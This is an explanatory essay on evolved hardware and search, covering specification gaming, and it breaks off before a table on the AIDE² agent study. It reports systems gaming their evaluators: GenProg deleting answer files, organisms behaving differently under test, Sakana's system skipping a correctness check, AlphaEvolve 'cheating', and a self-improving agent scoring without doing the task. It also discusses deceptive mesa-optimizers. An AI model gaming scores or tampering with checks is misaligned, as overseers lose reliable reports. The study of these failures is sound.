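The circuit appears to be completely inactive during the interval it measures. Thompson and Layzell found that power consumption fell to its resting level, saw no activity in any of the loops, and caught no brief circulating pulses with a detector they designed for the purpose. They also ruled out the chip heating itself as the explanation. Something that is not in the logic diagram must therefore change slowly while the input is high. They guessed that electric charge builds up or drains away in some unintended capacitance on the chip, but they could not confirm it. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the circuit's behaviour. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a later paper by Jon Bird and Layzell, still describes this capacitance only as a possibility.

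The analysis largely explained the unconnected cells. They all lie on or next to the paths that carry signals from the first part to the other two, where tiny delays matter. Changing those delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

Circuits with feedback can behave well for a long time and then abruptly change their behavior, and a five-second test would probably miss this. In Thompson's circuit, every high half-cycle returns the logic to the same state, so small errors have little chance to build up. Thompson and Layzell concluded that such a failure was very unlikely, although they still did not know how the circuit measured time. People can therefore establish that a design will keep working without fully explaining why it works.

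A full explanation is easier when a circuit evolves in simulation. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a simulated circuit that Thompson had evolved to oscillate at 4 kHz, using 100 gates that each reacted in about a nanosecond. The slow signal came from two fast oscillations with nearly the same frequency, which repeatedly drifted in and out of step. For example, signals at 100.000 MHz and 100.004 MHz come into step 4,000 times a second. The simulation contained only effects that people had programmed into it, so no unknown property of the silicon could be responsible. However, Layzell points out that a simulated circuit that uses its components in unusual ways is unlikely to work on real hardware.

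### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Layzell built the evolvable motherboard to make such circuits easier to study. It is a board of electronic switches that can connect components in any combination. In the experiment that Bird and Layzell describe, the components were ten transistors, and the goal was a steady 25 kHz oscillation without any capacitors. The fitness of a circuit was

> a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

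Here a is the strength of the output signal, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. A perfectly steady signal adds 25,000k to the score at 25 kHz and 20,000k at 20 kHz. If the readings range from 10 to 20 kHz, the fraction halves the second term. Below 60 Hz, only the strength counts, so that circuits could not score for frequency by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the mains.

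Ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only real oscillation, the search had no partial successes to improve, so he also rewarded strong output, even if it was just noise. Ten of 20 runs then produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

Some of the other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, and the radio signals were steady enough to score well during the two milliseconds of measurement.

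The successful oscillators also had hidden dependencies. Replacing their transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after a reload, whether the iron was on or off. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed through it to ground. A later simulation confirmed this by replacing the oscilloscope with a resistor.

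Bird and Layzell could explain why the accidental radios scored well, but these circuits did the wrong job. The oscillators did the right job, at least in that laboratory, but it was difficult to establish exactly how. Whether people can explain a design therefore doesn't determine whether it is correct.

### Is it still true of modern chips?

Research on evolving circuits directly on FPGAs almost stopped after the 1990s. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) mainly blame the manufacturer, Xilinx, for discontinuing the chips Thompson had used. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit did, but later manufacturers kept this secret. Other researchers blamed slow testing and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Both explanations are plausible, since Whitley and colleagues also call the time it takes to load each circuit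 their main obstacle.

They were able to resume the work because engineers had decoded the configuration bits of a cheap modern chip. They first loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a difference of almost 6% between chips that are supposed to be identical.

They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. It produced no output on two of them and a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output disappeared, and normal behaviour returned once the chip had cooled. After being refrigerated at 7 °C, the circuit produced no output until it had warmed up for several minutes.

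Even at room temperature, the circuit was a poor oscillator. The evaluator counted pulses for one second and compared the total with the target, so it could not distinguish evenly spaced pulses from irregular ones. The circuit's pulses were irregular, and its frequency varied by up to 100 Hz from the target. These results support Thompson's observation that evolved circuits can depend on a particular chip, but they don't replicate his main result. In 2021, Whitley and colleagues were still trying to evolve a new tone discriminator.

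### NASA's antenna

Evolved hardware can also be dependable enough to fly in space. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched on 22 March 2006, used an evolved antenna on three small satellites. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The antenna looks like a bent paper clip, and Linden, Hornby and colleagues thought an expert would be unlikely to produce that shape.

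In one version of the search, the genome was a small program whose commands added a piece of wire of a given length or rotated the direction of the next piece. A simulator calculated how each antenna would perform, and the search minimised the product of three numbers. One measured how much of the signal would bounce back towards the transmitter, and the other two how well the antenna covered the required directions.

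The formula penalised serious weaknesses more heavily than small ones. For most directions, the team set a target gain (signal strength in that direction) of 2 decibels and a lower limit of 0. A gain of 2 or more received no penalty, and a gain of 1 received a penalty of 1. A gain of −1 received a penalty of 5, made up of 2 for falling to the limit and 3 for the decibel below it. The formula then multiplied each penalty by a weight for that direction and added the results.

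The initial design took about ten hours of computing, according to SpaceNews. While the first evolved antenna was being tested, the mission moved to a lower orbit, where the antenna also had to transmit straight up. The first design had four identical arms, and the team knew that this symmetry would cancel the signal in that direction. They needed this understanding of the physics to choose a new search space, which contained only antennas with a single arm. They also adjusted the fitness function, and the search found a new shape that they had built as a prototype within a month.

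A contractor had designed a conventional antenna for the same mission. On a model of the satellite, efficiency was 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one of each type, and 93% with two evolved antennas. The evolved antenna also took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five months for the conventional one. These differences are large, but the comparison is with only one contractor's design, and another engineer might have matched the evolved antenna.

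Nobody can give a reason for each bend in the wire. That matters much less here than it did for Thompson's circuit, because the simulator contained all the physics that the search could use, and measurements of the finished antenna in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio reflections, confirmed its predictions. Hornby and colleagues also varied designs at random to imitate manufacturing errors and kept the worse score, so an antenna that needed bends too precise to manufacture would have scored poorly. Thompson's plan to test circuits on ten chips follows the same principle.

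### Radio chips made of pixels

Radio chips contain metal structures that filter signals or carry them between components. Engineers have traditionally picked these from templates based on textbook theory. In a newer approach called inverse design, they specify the behaviour they want, and an algorithm searches for a shape that produces it, often by filling in squares on a grid. Even a 16 × 16 grid has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible patterns, and very few resemble a textbook component.

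Only some of these designs come from evolution. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) says a genetic algorithm often places the squares. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) describes several alternatives, and the related work in *End-to-End Neural Modeling of EM Response and Design Performance* (2026) adds examples from working circuits. The table compares the main methods.

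| Method | How it finds a shape | Is it evolutionary? |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | changes and combines patterns, and keeps the best | yes |
| Direct binary search | flips one square at a time and keeps changes that help | no, it improves a single design |
| Particle swarm | moves many candidates towards the best ones found so far | loosely related |
| Diffusion | a trained network gradually turns noise into a suitable shape | no |
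| Reinforcement learning | trains a network to make choices that earn high scores | no |

Some of the best-known chips come from Kaushik Sengupta's research group. In 2025, the group presented power amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 GHz in a paper cited by *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026). According to its title, the 2025 work used "reinforcement learning and inverse methods", so it would be wrong to call these amplifiers examples of evolution without further evidence.

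Many of these projects also use a neural network to predict how a shape will behave, because a full electromagnetic simulation is slow. As with other proxy scores, the search may favour shapes whose performance the network overestimates, so the finished design still needs a full simulation or a measurement.

*Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* tests whether a language model can explain a pattern of squares by translating it into an equivalent circuit, a simple network of standard components that behaves the same way. The model also has to repair faulty designs with small changes, which an electromagnetic simulation then checks. Engineers can learn why a shape works from a correct translation, and the simulation can catch a bad repair even if the translation is wrong.

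### Counterintuitive circuits in Google's chips

AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite programs, has also changed circuits in Google's AI chips, called TPUs. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices that engineers had already heavily optimised. AlphaEvolve wrote the change in Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits, so the engineers could read exactly what it had altered. The new circuit also had to pass checks that it still performed the same function.

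To see what such a check involves, suppose a circuit multiplies two whole numbers from 0 to 15 and stores the result in nine bits. The largest possible result is 15 × 15 = 225, which fits into eight bits, so the ninth is always 0 and engineers can safely remove it. They could confirm this by trying all 256 pairs of inputs. Two 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, and testing them all would take almost 600 years at a billion pairs per second. Engineers can instead use formal verification, which proves mathematically that two circuits always give the same result.

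In May 2026, Google DeepMind said its engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to optimise the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, described one of AlphaEvolve's circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the chips. He gave no details of the circuit, so outsiders can't judge how surprising it is. It may be the same circuit as the one in the 2025 announcement.

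A counterintuitive circuit is one that experienced engineers would not have expected to work well. They may not know why it is more efficient than the obvious design, but they can prove that it gives the right answers and measure how much power and space it saves. Thompson's circuit was much harder to trust. Its behaviour depended on properties of the chip that were not in any description of it, so nobody could have checked the circuit by reading its 1,800 bits.

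Verification works this well only because arithmetic has an exact right answer for every input, a standard that a neural network for classifying photographs lacks. Engineers could try to prove that a new network always gives the same answers as an old one, but then the new network would also make all the same mistakes.

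## Why do search results satisfy the test and miss the intention?

Few searches have a goal as exact as building an arithmetic circuit. Most use a score that only approximates what people want, and they return the design that scores highest. That design can fall short of what people want for three reasons. It may have scored well by luck, the score may reward something people did not want, or the score may be right in every situation tested while the design follows a rule that fails in others. Repeating the measurement can reveal luck but not the other two problems. For example, a design that exploits a fault in the evaluator will score just as well the second time.

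### The luckiest of a thousand designs

Suppose a search tests 1,000 equally good designs. Each measurement has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A single design has about one chance in 1,450 of scoring at least 1.6 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 50%. The search returns the highest scorer, so the design it returns typically appears about 1.6 points better than it is.

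The general formula is

> average overstatement = σ × E(n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and E(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. E(n) is 1.54 for 10 designs, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. With errors of 0.5 points, going from 100 designs to 10,000 therefore adds only about 0.7 points of luck. Halving the error halves the overstatement, whatever the number of designs.

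Real designs do differ in quality. If their true quality also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead is real. The table shows the result for 1,000 designs and errors of 0.5 points.

| Spread of true quality (τ) | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 0 | 1.62 |
| 0.2 | 1.75 | 0.24 | 1.50 |
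| 0.5 | 2.29 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1.0 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

Luck matters most when the designs are close in quality, as Yang and colleagues' random designs were.

Retraining the winner with a new random seed removes the luck that came from training, but not the luck that came from the validation images. If a classifier is 97% accurate, its measured accuracy on 10,000 randomly chosen images has a standard deviation of about 0.17 percentage points. Comparisons between designs are less affected, because the same images tend to be hard for all of them. Testing the winner on held-out images removes both kinds of luck.

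A design that wins by luck is usually still reasonable, but it performs worse than its score indicates. The other two problems can produce useless or harmful designs.

### Creatures that jumped without jumping

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 cases from 90 submissions for the version published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. A selection of favourites can't show how often such surprises happen, but they think a mismatch between score and intention is probably the most common kind.

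Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that never moved. To close this loophole, Krcah changed the score to how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above it. Some creatures then scored almost ten times as well by exploiting a new loophole. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air.

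The fault can also lie in the simulator. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that calculated motion in small time steps using the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The errors can create energy from nothing. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the step length and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a slow bounce (ω = 1 radian per second) gains 0.01% per step, while a fast one (ω = 50) gains 25%. Sims's search found creatures that moved through the water at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly.

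GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and with the files gone, it and the other programs in the population received perfect scores. This failure is more serious than the empty list because the candidate changed the evaluator, which made every later score meaningless.

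### Organisms that stopped when tested

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutation, so he tried to block any mutation that increased the replication rate. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

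Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs and to replicate quickly everywhere else. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, which helped but did not solve the problem. Some organisms now performed the tasks only at random. One that performed them half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test as a slow replicator, and its surviving copies could then replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each organism's line of descent.

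These organisms did not understand testing or plan to deceive anyone. The test removed fast mutants that replicated quickly during it and kept those that did not, so it favoured any mutation that made an organism behave differently in the two environments. The same could happen whenever a search rejects candidates for bad behaviour in a test they can distinguish from ordinary use.

Some surprising results are useful discoveries rather than loopholes. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for ways a damaged six-legged robot could walk, and sorted the results by how often each foot touched the ground. They thought walking without any foot touching the ground would be impossible, but the search found a simulated robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows. This was useful because they wanted as many ways of walking as possible. If they had wanted a robot that could carry something on its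 back, the same result would have been a failure. Whether a result is a loophole depends on what people want, and the score is the only information the search has about that.

### Recent loopholes

Researchers still encounter these problems. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a blog post from a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba, describes a student who evolved virtual soft robots. The graph showed only the best fitness scores, so it looked like the graph of a successful search, rising and then levelling off. But a video showed that the best robot exploited a fault in the physics simulation to fly away.

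Language models that write the mutations can exploit faults too. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines a language model with evolution to write faster code for GPUs. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside users soon found that some of them were not real. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let a program avoid the correctness check. A faster kernel should be easy to evaluate, as it was for Google DeepMind, but only if the correctness check works.

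Search can exploit loopholes even in mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the setup instead of solving the problem. Some setups relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. In others, the verifier checked only a limited number of points for a condition that had to hold everywhere.

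Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative, and the verifier checks it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, but it equals −1 halfway between them. If the score also rewards a low average, this function does very well, because its average over all x is 0. Checking ten times as many points rules out this function but not one that oscillates ten times as fast.

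A score that matches the goal exactly can also be hard to search with. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. The obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, gives no credit for near misses. They had more success with a score based on the distances between cylinders, which also made the search faster. Cylinders can score well on distance by being very close without touching, so someone still has to check the final arrangement against the original goal.

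*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that uses AlphaEvolve, leaves this work to mathematicians, who have to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics, interpret the results and prove any general statement. AlphaEvolve searches for examples in these experiments and does not prove theorems. In an illustrative problem, programs propose the centres of circles, and the evaluator rejects malformed answers, calculates the radius and returns it as the score. The paper notes that the search can try any kind of code once the evaluator is correct. Most of the cases above went wrong because their evaluators were not correct.

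### A model of search towards the wrong target

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to ask whether faster search makes a wrong target more harmful. In the model, each member of a population chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*. In each generation, *a* succeeds for everyone with probability p, and otherwise *b* does. Members that chose the successful action have m offspring each, and the rest have none.

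Let f be the share of a lineage that chooses *a*. The lineage grows by a factor of mf when *a* succeeds and m(1 − f) when *b* succeeds. Its average logarithmic growth is therefore

> log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. A lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time *b* succeeded, so it pays to divide the risk. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by having any other f its growth regret:

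> R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p = 0.6 and f = 0.4, the regret is 0.081, so the lineage's growth factor per generation is typically about 8% smaller than that of the best possible lineage. For small gaps between f and p, doubling the gap roughly quadruples the regret.

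An agent in the model can also search for better behaviour. In each generation it produces n variants. Each variant closes a random share of the gap between the current f and a target, up to a maximum share ρ. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target, and a learning step closes a further share λ of the remaining gap. This gives

> new gap = (1 − λ)(1 − ρU) × old gap

where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. More variants make U larger on average, so the gap closes faster.

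Search reduces regret much faster than natural selection alone when its target is the true optimum. Lo and Zhao simulated a change in p from 0.4 to 0.6, with ρ = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and one member in 10,000 already behaving in the new best way. Natural selection alone took about 145 generations to reduce regret to 1% of its initial value. Agents that searched took 6.2 generations with one variant each time and 3.9 with ten.

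Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a wrong target. They prove that the agent approaches it just as fast as it would approach the right one, and that more variants still speed this up. The agent keeps improving when measured against the wrong target, but its true regret ends up at a positive value that depends only on p and the wrong target. Adding variants cannot reduce that value.

This example applies their rule to an agent that starts at f = 0.4, where the best value is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.8. It uses the same ρ and λ as above and replaces U with its average, which is 1/2 for one variant and 10/11 for ten.

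| Generation | f with one variant | True regret | f with ten variants | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.081 | 0.40 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.010 | 0.60 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.013 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.049 | 0.79 | 0.091 |
| in the long run | 0.80 | 0.105 | 0.80 | 0.105 |

Both agents pass close to the best behaviour and continue until their behaviour is worse than at the start. The evaluator's score improves at every step, so it doesn't show when to stop. The agent with ten variants reaches the wrong target sooner, so people have less time to notice.

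The population can still recover in this model because it includes a second lineage that already behaves optimally. Real outcomes decide which lineage grows, so the second lineage eventually takes over. In the long run, the population's regret falls at a rate of twice the agent's final regret. A tenfold fall takes about 11 generations with a target of 0.8 and about 5,500 with a target of 0.61, although an error as small as the latter also does little harm. An architecture search usually has no equivalent of this second lineage. The evaluator makes every selection, and real outcomes matter only once people start to use the design.

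The model makes strong assumptions. Behaviour is a single number, every variant moves towards the target, there is no mutation, and the evaluator never changes or makes random errors. The main conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that search moves towards the evaluator's target. The theorem shows that speed and direction are separate, but it is not evidence of how often real evaluators have the wrong target.

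The model may also understate the danger of a larger search, because it gives the same final error for any number of variants. In practice, a larger search may find faults that a smaller one would miss. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a fault and outscores every design that doesn't. A search that draws 100 independent candidates has a 1% chance of including one that does. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. An evolutionary search that finds such a candidate will then usually breed more like it.

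### Right answers for the wrong reason

A design can also fail when the score rewards exactly what people want. In one case that Lehman and colleagues describe, networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so evolution could not build the answers into the networks. Some networks still did very well, even though they had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs.

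The researchers had always alternated food and poison. The networks had evolved to reverse their most recent reward, so they ate every other object without identifying it. This rule made them eat food and avoid poison, as the researchers wanted, and it earned the same score during the search as identifying each object would have. When the researchers randomised the order, the shortcut stopped working.

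*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers a more worrying version of this problem. A search could produce a system that itself plans how to achieve some goal, which they call a mesa-optimizer. On sufficiently varied tasks, a candidate that can plan may do better than one with a fixed response to each situation, so the search may select it. But the search measures only what a candidate does, not why, so planners with many different goals could score well. Outside the conditions of the search, a planner with the wrong goal could very capably pursue something nobody wanted.

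Their best-known example is biological evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and it eventually produced people, who can plan. But people generally want things such as food, sex and company, which in the past tended to lead to more descendants. Few people try to have as many descendants as possible, and contraception lets people have sex without having children.

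Hubinger and colleagues also discuss a system that understands that people will modify it if it scores badly. Such a system could score well to protect a different goal, then pursue that goal once it was no longer at risk of being modified. Its behavior could look much like that of Ofria's organisms, but it would have to understand the test, which the organisms did not.

### How good is the comparison with biology?

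Quintin Pope objects in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that evolution never trained human brains directly. Evolution selected genes, which build a brain that can learn and finds some experiences rewarding. Most of what an adult wants then develops through a lifetime of learning. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour, often many thousands of times. A gap between what evolution selected for and what humans want therefore doesn't show that ordinary training would leave a similar gap.

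This is a good reason not to apply the human example directly to ordinary training. But the underlying problem remains, because gradient descent also corrects only errors that appear on the training examples. Two sets of weights that behave identically on those examples have the same loss, even if they behave differently elsewhere.

The objection is weaker for architecture search, where inheritance resembles biological inheritance. In regularized evolution, offspring inherit the parent's architecture but not its trained weights, much as children inherit genes but not what their parents have learned.

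However, people usually choose the loss for training the weights, whereas biological evolution also shaped what brains find rewarding. The architecture affects which solution training finds, but it doesn't usually supply a new objective. The comparison with biology is closer for searches that can change the learning process, such as *AutoML-Zero*, or the loss function, as AlphaEvolve did in its work on matrix multiplication, and less close for NEAT, which evolves the weights directly.

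The human example shows that selection can produce planners whose goals differ from the selection criterion, but a single case is little evidence of how often this would happen in artificial searches. The evolved networks and circuits described so far fail in a simpler way, because they follow rules that work only under the test conditions. None of them is known to have a goal of its own.

### Is evolution worse than other methods?

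Evolution can exploit a wider range of faults than ordinary gradient training. It can use anything that raises the score, including errors in the simulator, the operating system or the test files, whereas following the gradient of an image classifier's loss cannot lead the classifier to delete a file. But networks trained with gradients can still learn shortcuts from regularities in their data, and evolved candidates can delete files only if they can run code that does so.

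Reinforcement learning, like evolution, needs only a score, so it is the fairer comparison. The most direct evidence is Qiu and colleagues' experiment with short answers, in which GRPO sometimes exploited the reward and the evolution strategy did not. The reward was

> −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

If the question asks for a primary colour, the answer "Red" earns the maximum reward of zero, and so do any three meaningless symbols. Qiu and colleagues suggest another reason, besides averaging over many altered networks, for the difference between GRPO and their evolution strategy. GRPO makes random choices at every token, which gives it many chances to produce a single symbol that exploits the reward. The evolution strategy adds random noise only to the weights, and each altered copy then answers without randomness.

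Evolution strategies are not safe in general. Researchers at the University of Freiburg used one to train a network to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and it learned to exploit two bugs. In the first, the player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and earned points for the kill without losing a life. In the second, a sequence of moves completed the first level but left the game stuck there, with the platforms blinking and the score rising rapidly. The second bug raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about it.

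The same problem arises without evolution or reinforcement learning. Lo and Zhao cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found that stronger optimization against a learned reward model can widen the gap between the measured reward and true quality. One of the methods in that study generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which is a form of random search. This method involves no breeding or training during the search, but it can still select an answer whose score is too high for its quality.

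The main cause therefore seems to be strong selection by an imperfect score, and there is little evidence that evolution is worse than reinforcement learning in this respect. The anecdotes can't settle the question because they come almost entirely from people who work on evolution, and Qiu and colleagues' controlled comparison is too small. The number of candidates, the quality of the evaluator and what candidates are allowed to change probably matter more than whether the search uses evolution or reinforcement learning.

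Evolution has an unusual side effect called bloat, in which programs often fill up with code that does nothing, even though the score gives no credit for it. Suppose a program has 20 working instructions, and each mutation changes one instruction at random. Every mutation then changes working code, which usually does harm. If the program also has 80 useless instructions, 80% of its offspring work exactly as before. The longer program scores no better, but more of its offspring survive. In a related case, researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, and it fell to zero. That avoided harmful changes in the short term but also prevented any further improvement.

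Bloat is less dangerous than a program that deletes its test files, but it slows the search and can leave people with much more code to read when they try to understand a design.

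## What are the risks when AI agents are themselves evolved?

In most of the searches described so far, people wrote the procedure that proposes new candidates, and it stayed the same throughout. Some newer searches evolve AI agents, so a candidate that does well can help make the next candidates.

Researchers call the code around an agent's language model the harness. It contains the prompts the model receives, the tools it can use, its notes from earlier tasks and the rules for deciding what to try next. Evolving an agent usually means changing the harness while the model's weights stay fixed. For example, a change might replace a tool that rewrites a whole file with one that edits single lines.

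A faulty image classifier only misclassifies images, but a faulty agent can also pass its fault on to the successors it writes. Because an agent can run code, it may also be able to change the evaluator, as the GenProg candidate did when it deleted the stored answers.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. For example, an extra tool may help an agent that uses one model and confuse an agent that uses another, and the only way to find out is to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests changes instead of requiring proof.

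Their search starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
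4. The outer program tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is low.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has, so that the search doesn't breed only from its current best agent. A simplified version of the rule divides the score by one plus the number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets 50/5 = 10, while an agent that solves 30% and has none gets 30/1 = 30, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to be the next parent.

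After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of faults in software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The changes the agents made to themselves included better editing tools and better ways of handling long texts. Luck can't explain gains of this size, because if all 80 agents had a true success rate of 20% and each tried 200 tasks, the highest score would typically be about 27%.

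Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agents did not improve the editing. In the other, the search had no archive and always continued from the latest agent. Both did worse than the full version.

The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at editing itself. The first comparison supports this, since improved agents were better editors than the original agent. But the benchmark score doesn't measure whether an agent stays within its permissions, so a change that removes a safeguard counts as an improvement if the agent then solves one more task.

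Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach), had people oversee the experiments and recorded every change. Even so, one variant scored well without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, so such a trick can spread to their descendants unless someone notices it.

### How much can the agents change?

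The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the archive, the benchmark or the rule that chose parents. They also did not change the language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could let agents change the outer program and train new models.

Other systems already go further in some ways. *Hyperagents* (2026) and *Gödel Agent* (2025) let the system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a parent by the performance of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks but its descendants average 45%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 60%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule favours A if both have the same number of children, but the clade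 rule favours B.

Breeding from B makes sense if the aim is a better final agent. The search then also selects for the ability to produce good successors, which nobody can detect by testing a single agent once. If B's descendants do well because B's code includes a way to inflate scores, the clade rule would still favour B.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares self-improving AI systems by how long a change lasts, what the system can alter, and how much of the self-improvement loop runs without outside help. These can vary separately. For example, a chatbot that keeps notes between conversations makes lasting changes but can't alter its own update procedure. A system that edits its evaluator is riskier than one that edits only its tools, because a mistake in the evaluator affects every later choice.

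### Two loops with separate scores

In September 2026, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI published *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a study of a system called AIDE². The system has two loops, one inside the other, and is designed to keep the agents from optimising the score that determines whether they survive.

In the inner loop, an agent receives some code and tries to improve it, for example by training a more accurate model. It sees a public score after each attempt. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the system scores on private data that the agent never saw. The agent's grade is the average over T tasks:

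> g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

where r₁ is the private score of the solution that agent *a* submitted for the first task. The outer loop rewrites the agent's code and keeps the new version only if its grade is higher.

For example, suppose the current agent averages 0.75 on both the public and private scores. A rewrite that makes the agent tune its solutions closely to the public data might score 0.80 in public and 0.72 in private. The outer loop would reject this rewrite because it uses the private score, but would accept it if both loops used the public score. In practice, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score.

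The main run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites. Seven were accepted as improvements and raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that people at Weco had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The average accepted gain in the main run was about 0.011. Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, so some of the seven gains may have been luck.

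Tests that were not used in the selection show that the overall improvement was real. The table compares the starting agent, the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85, and the human-designed agent. Higher is better in every column except the last.

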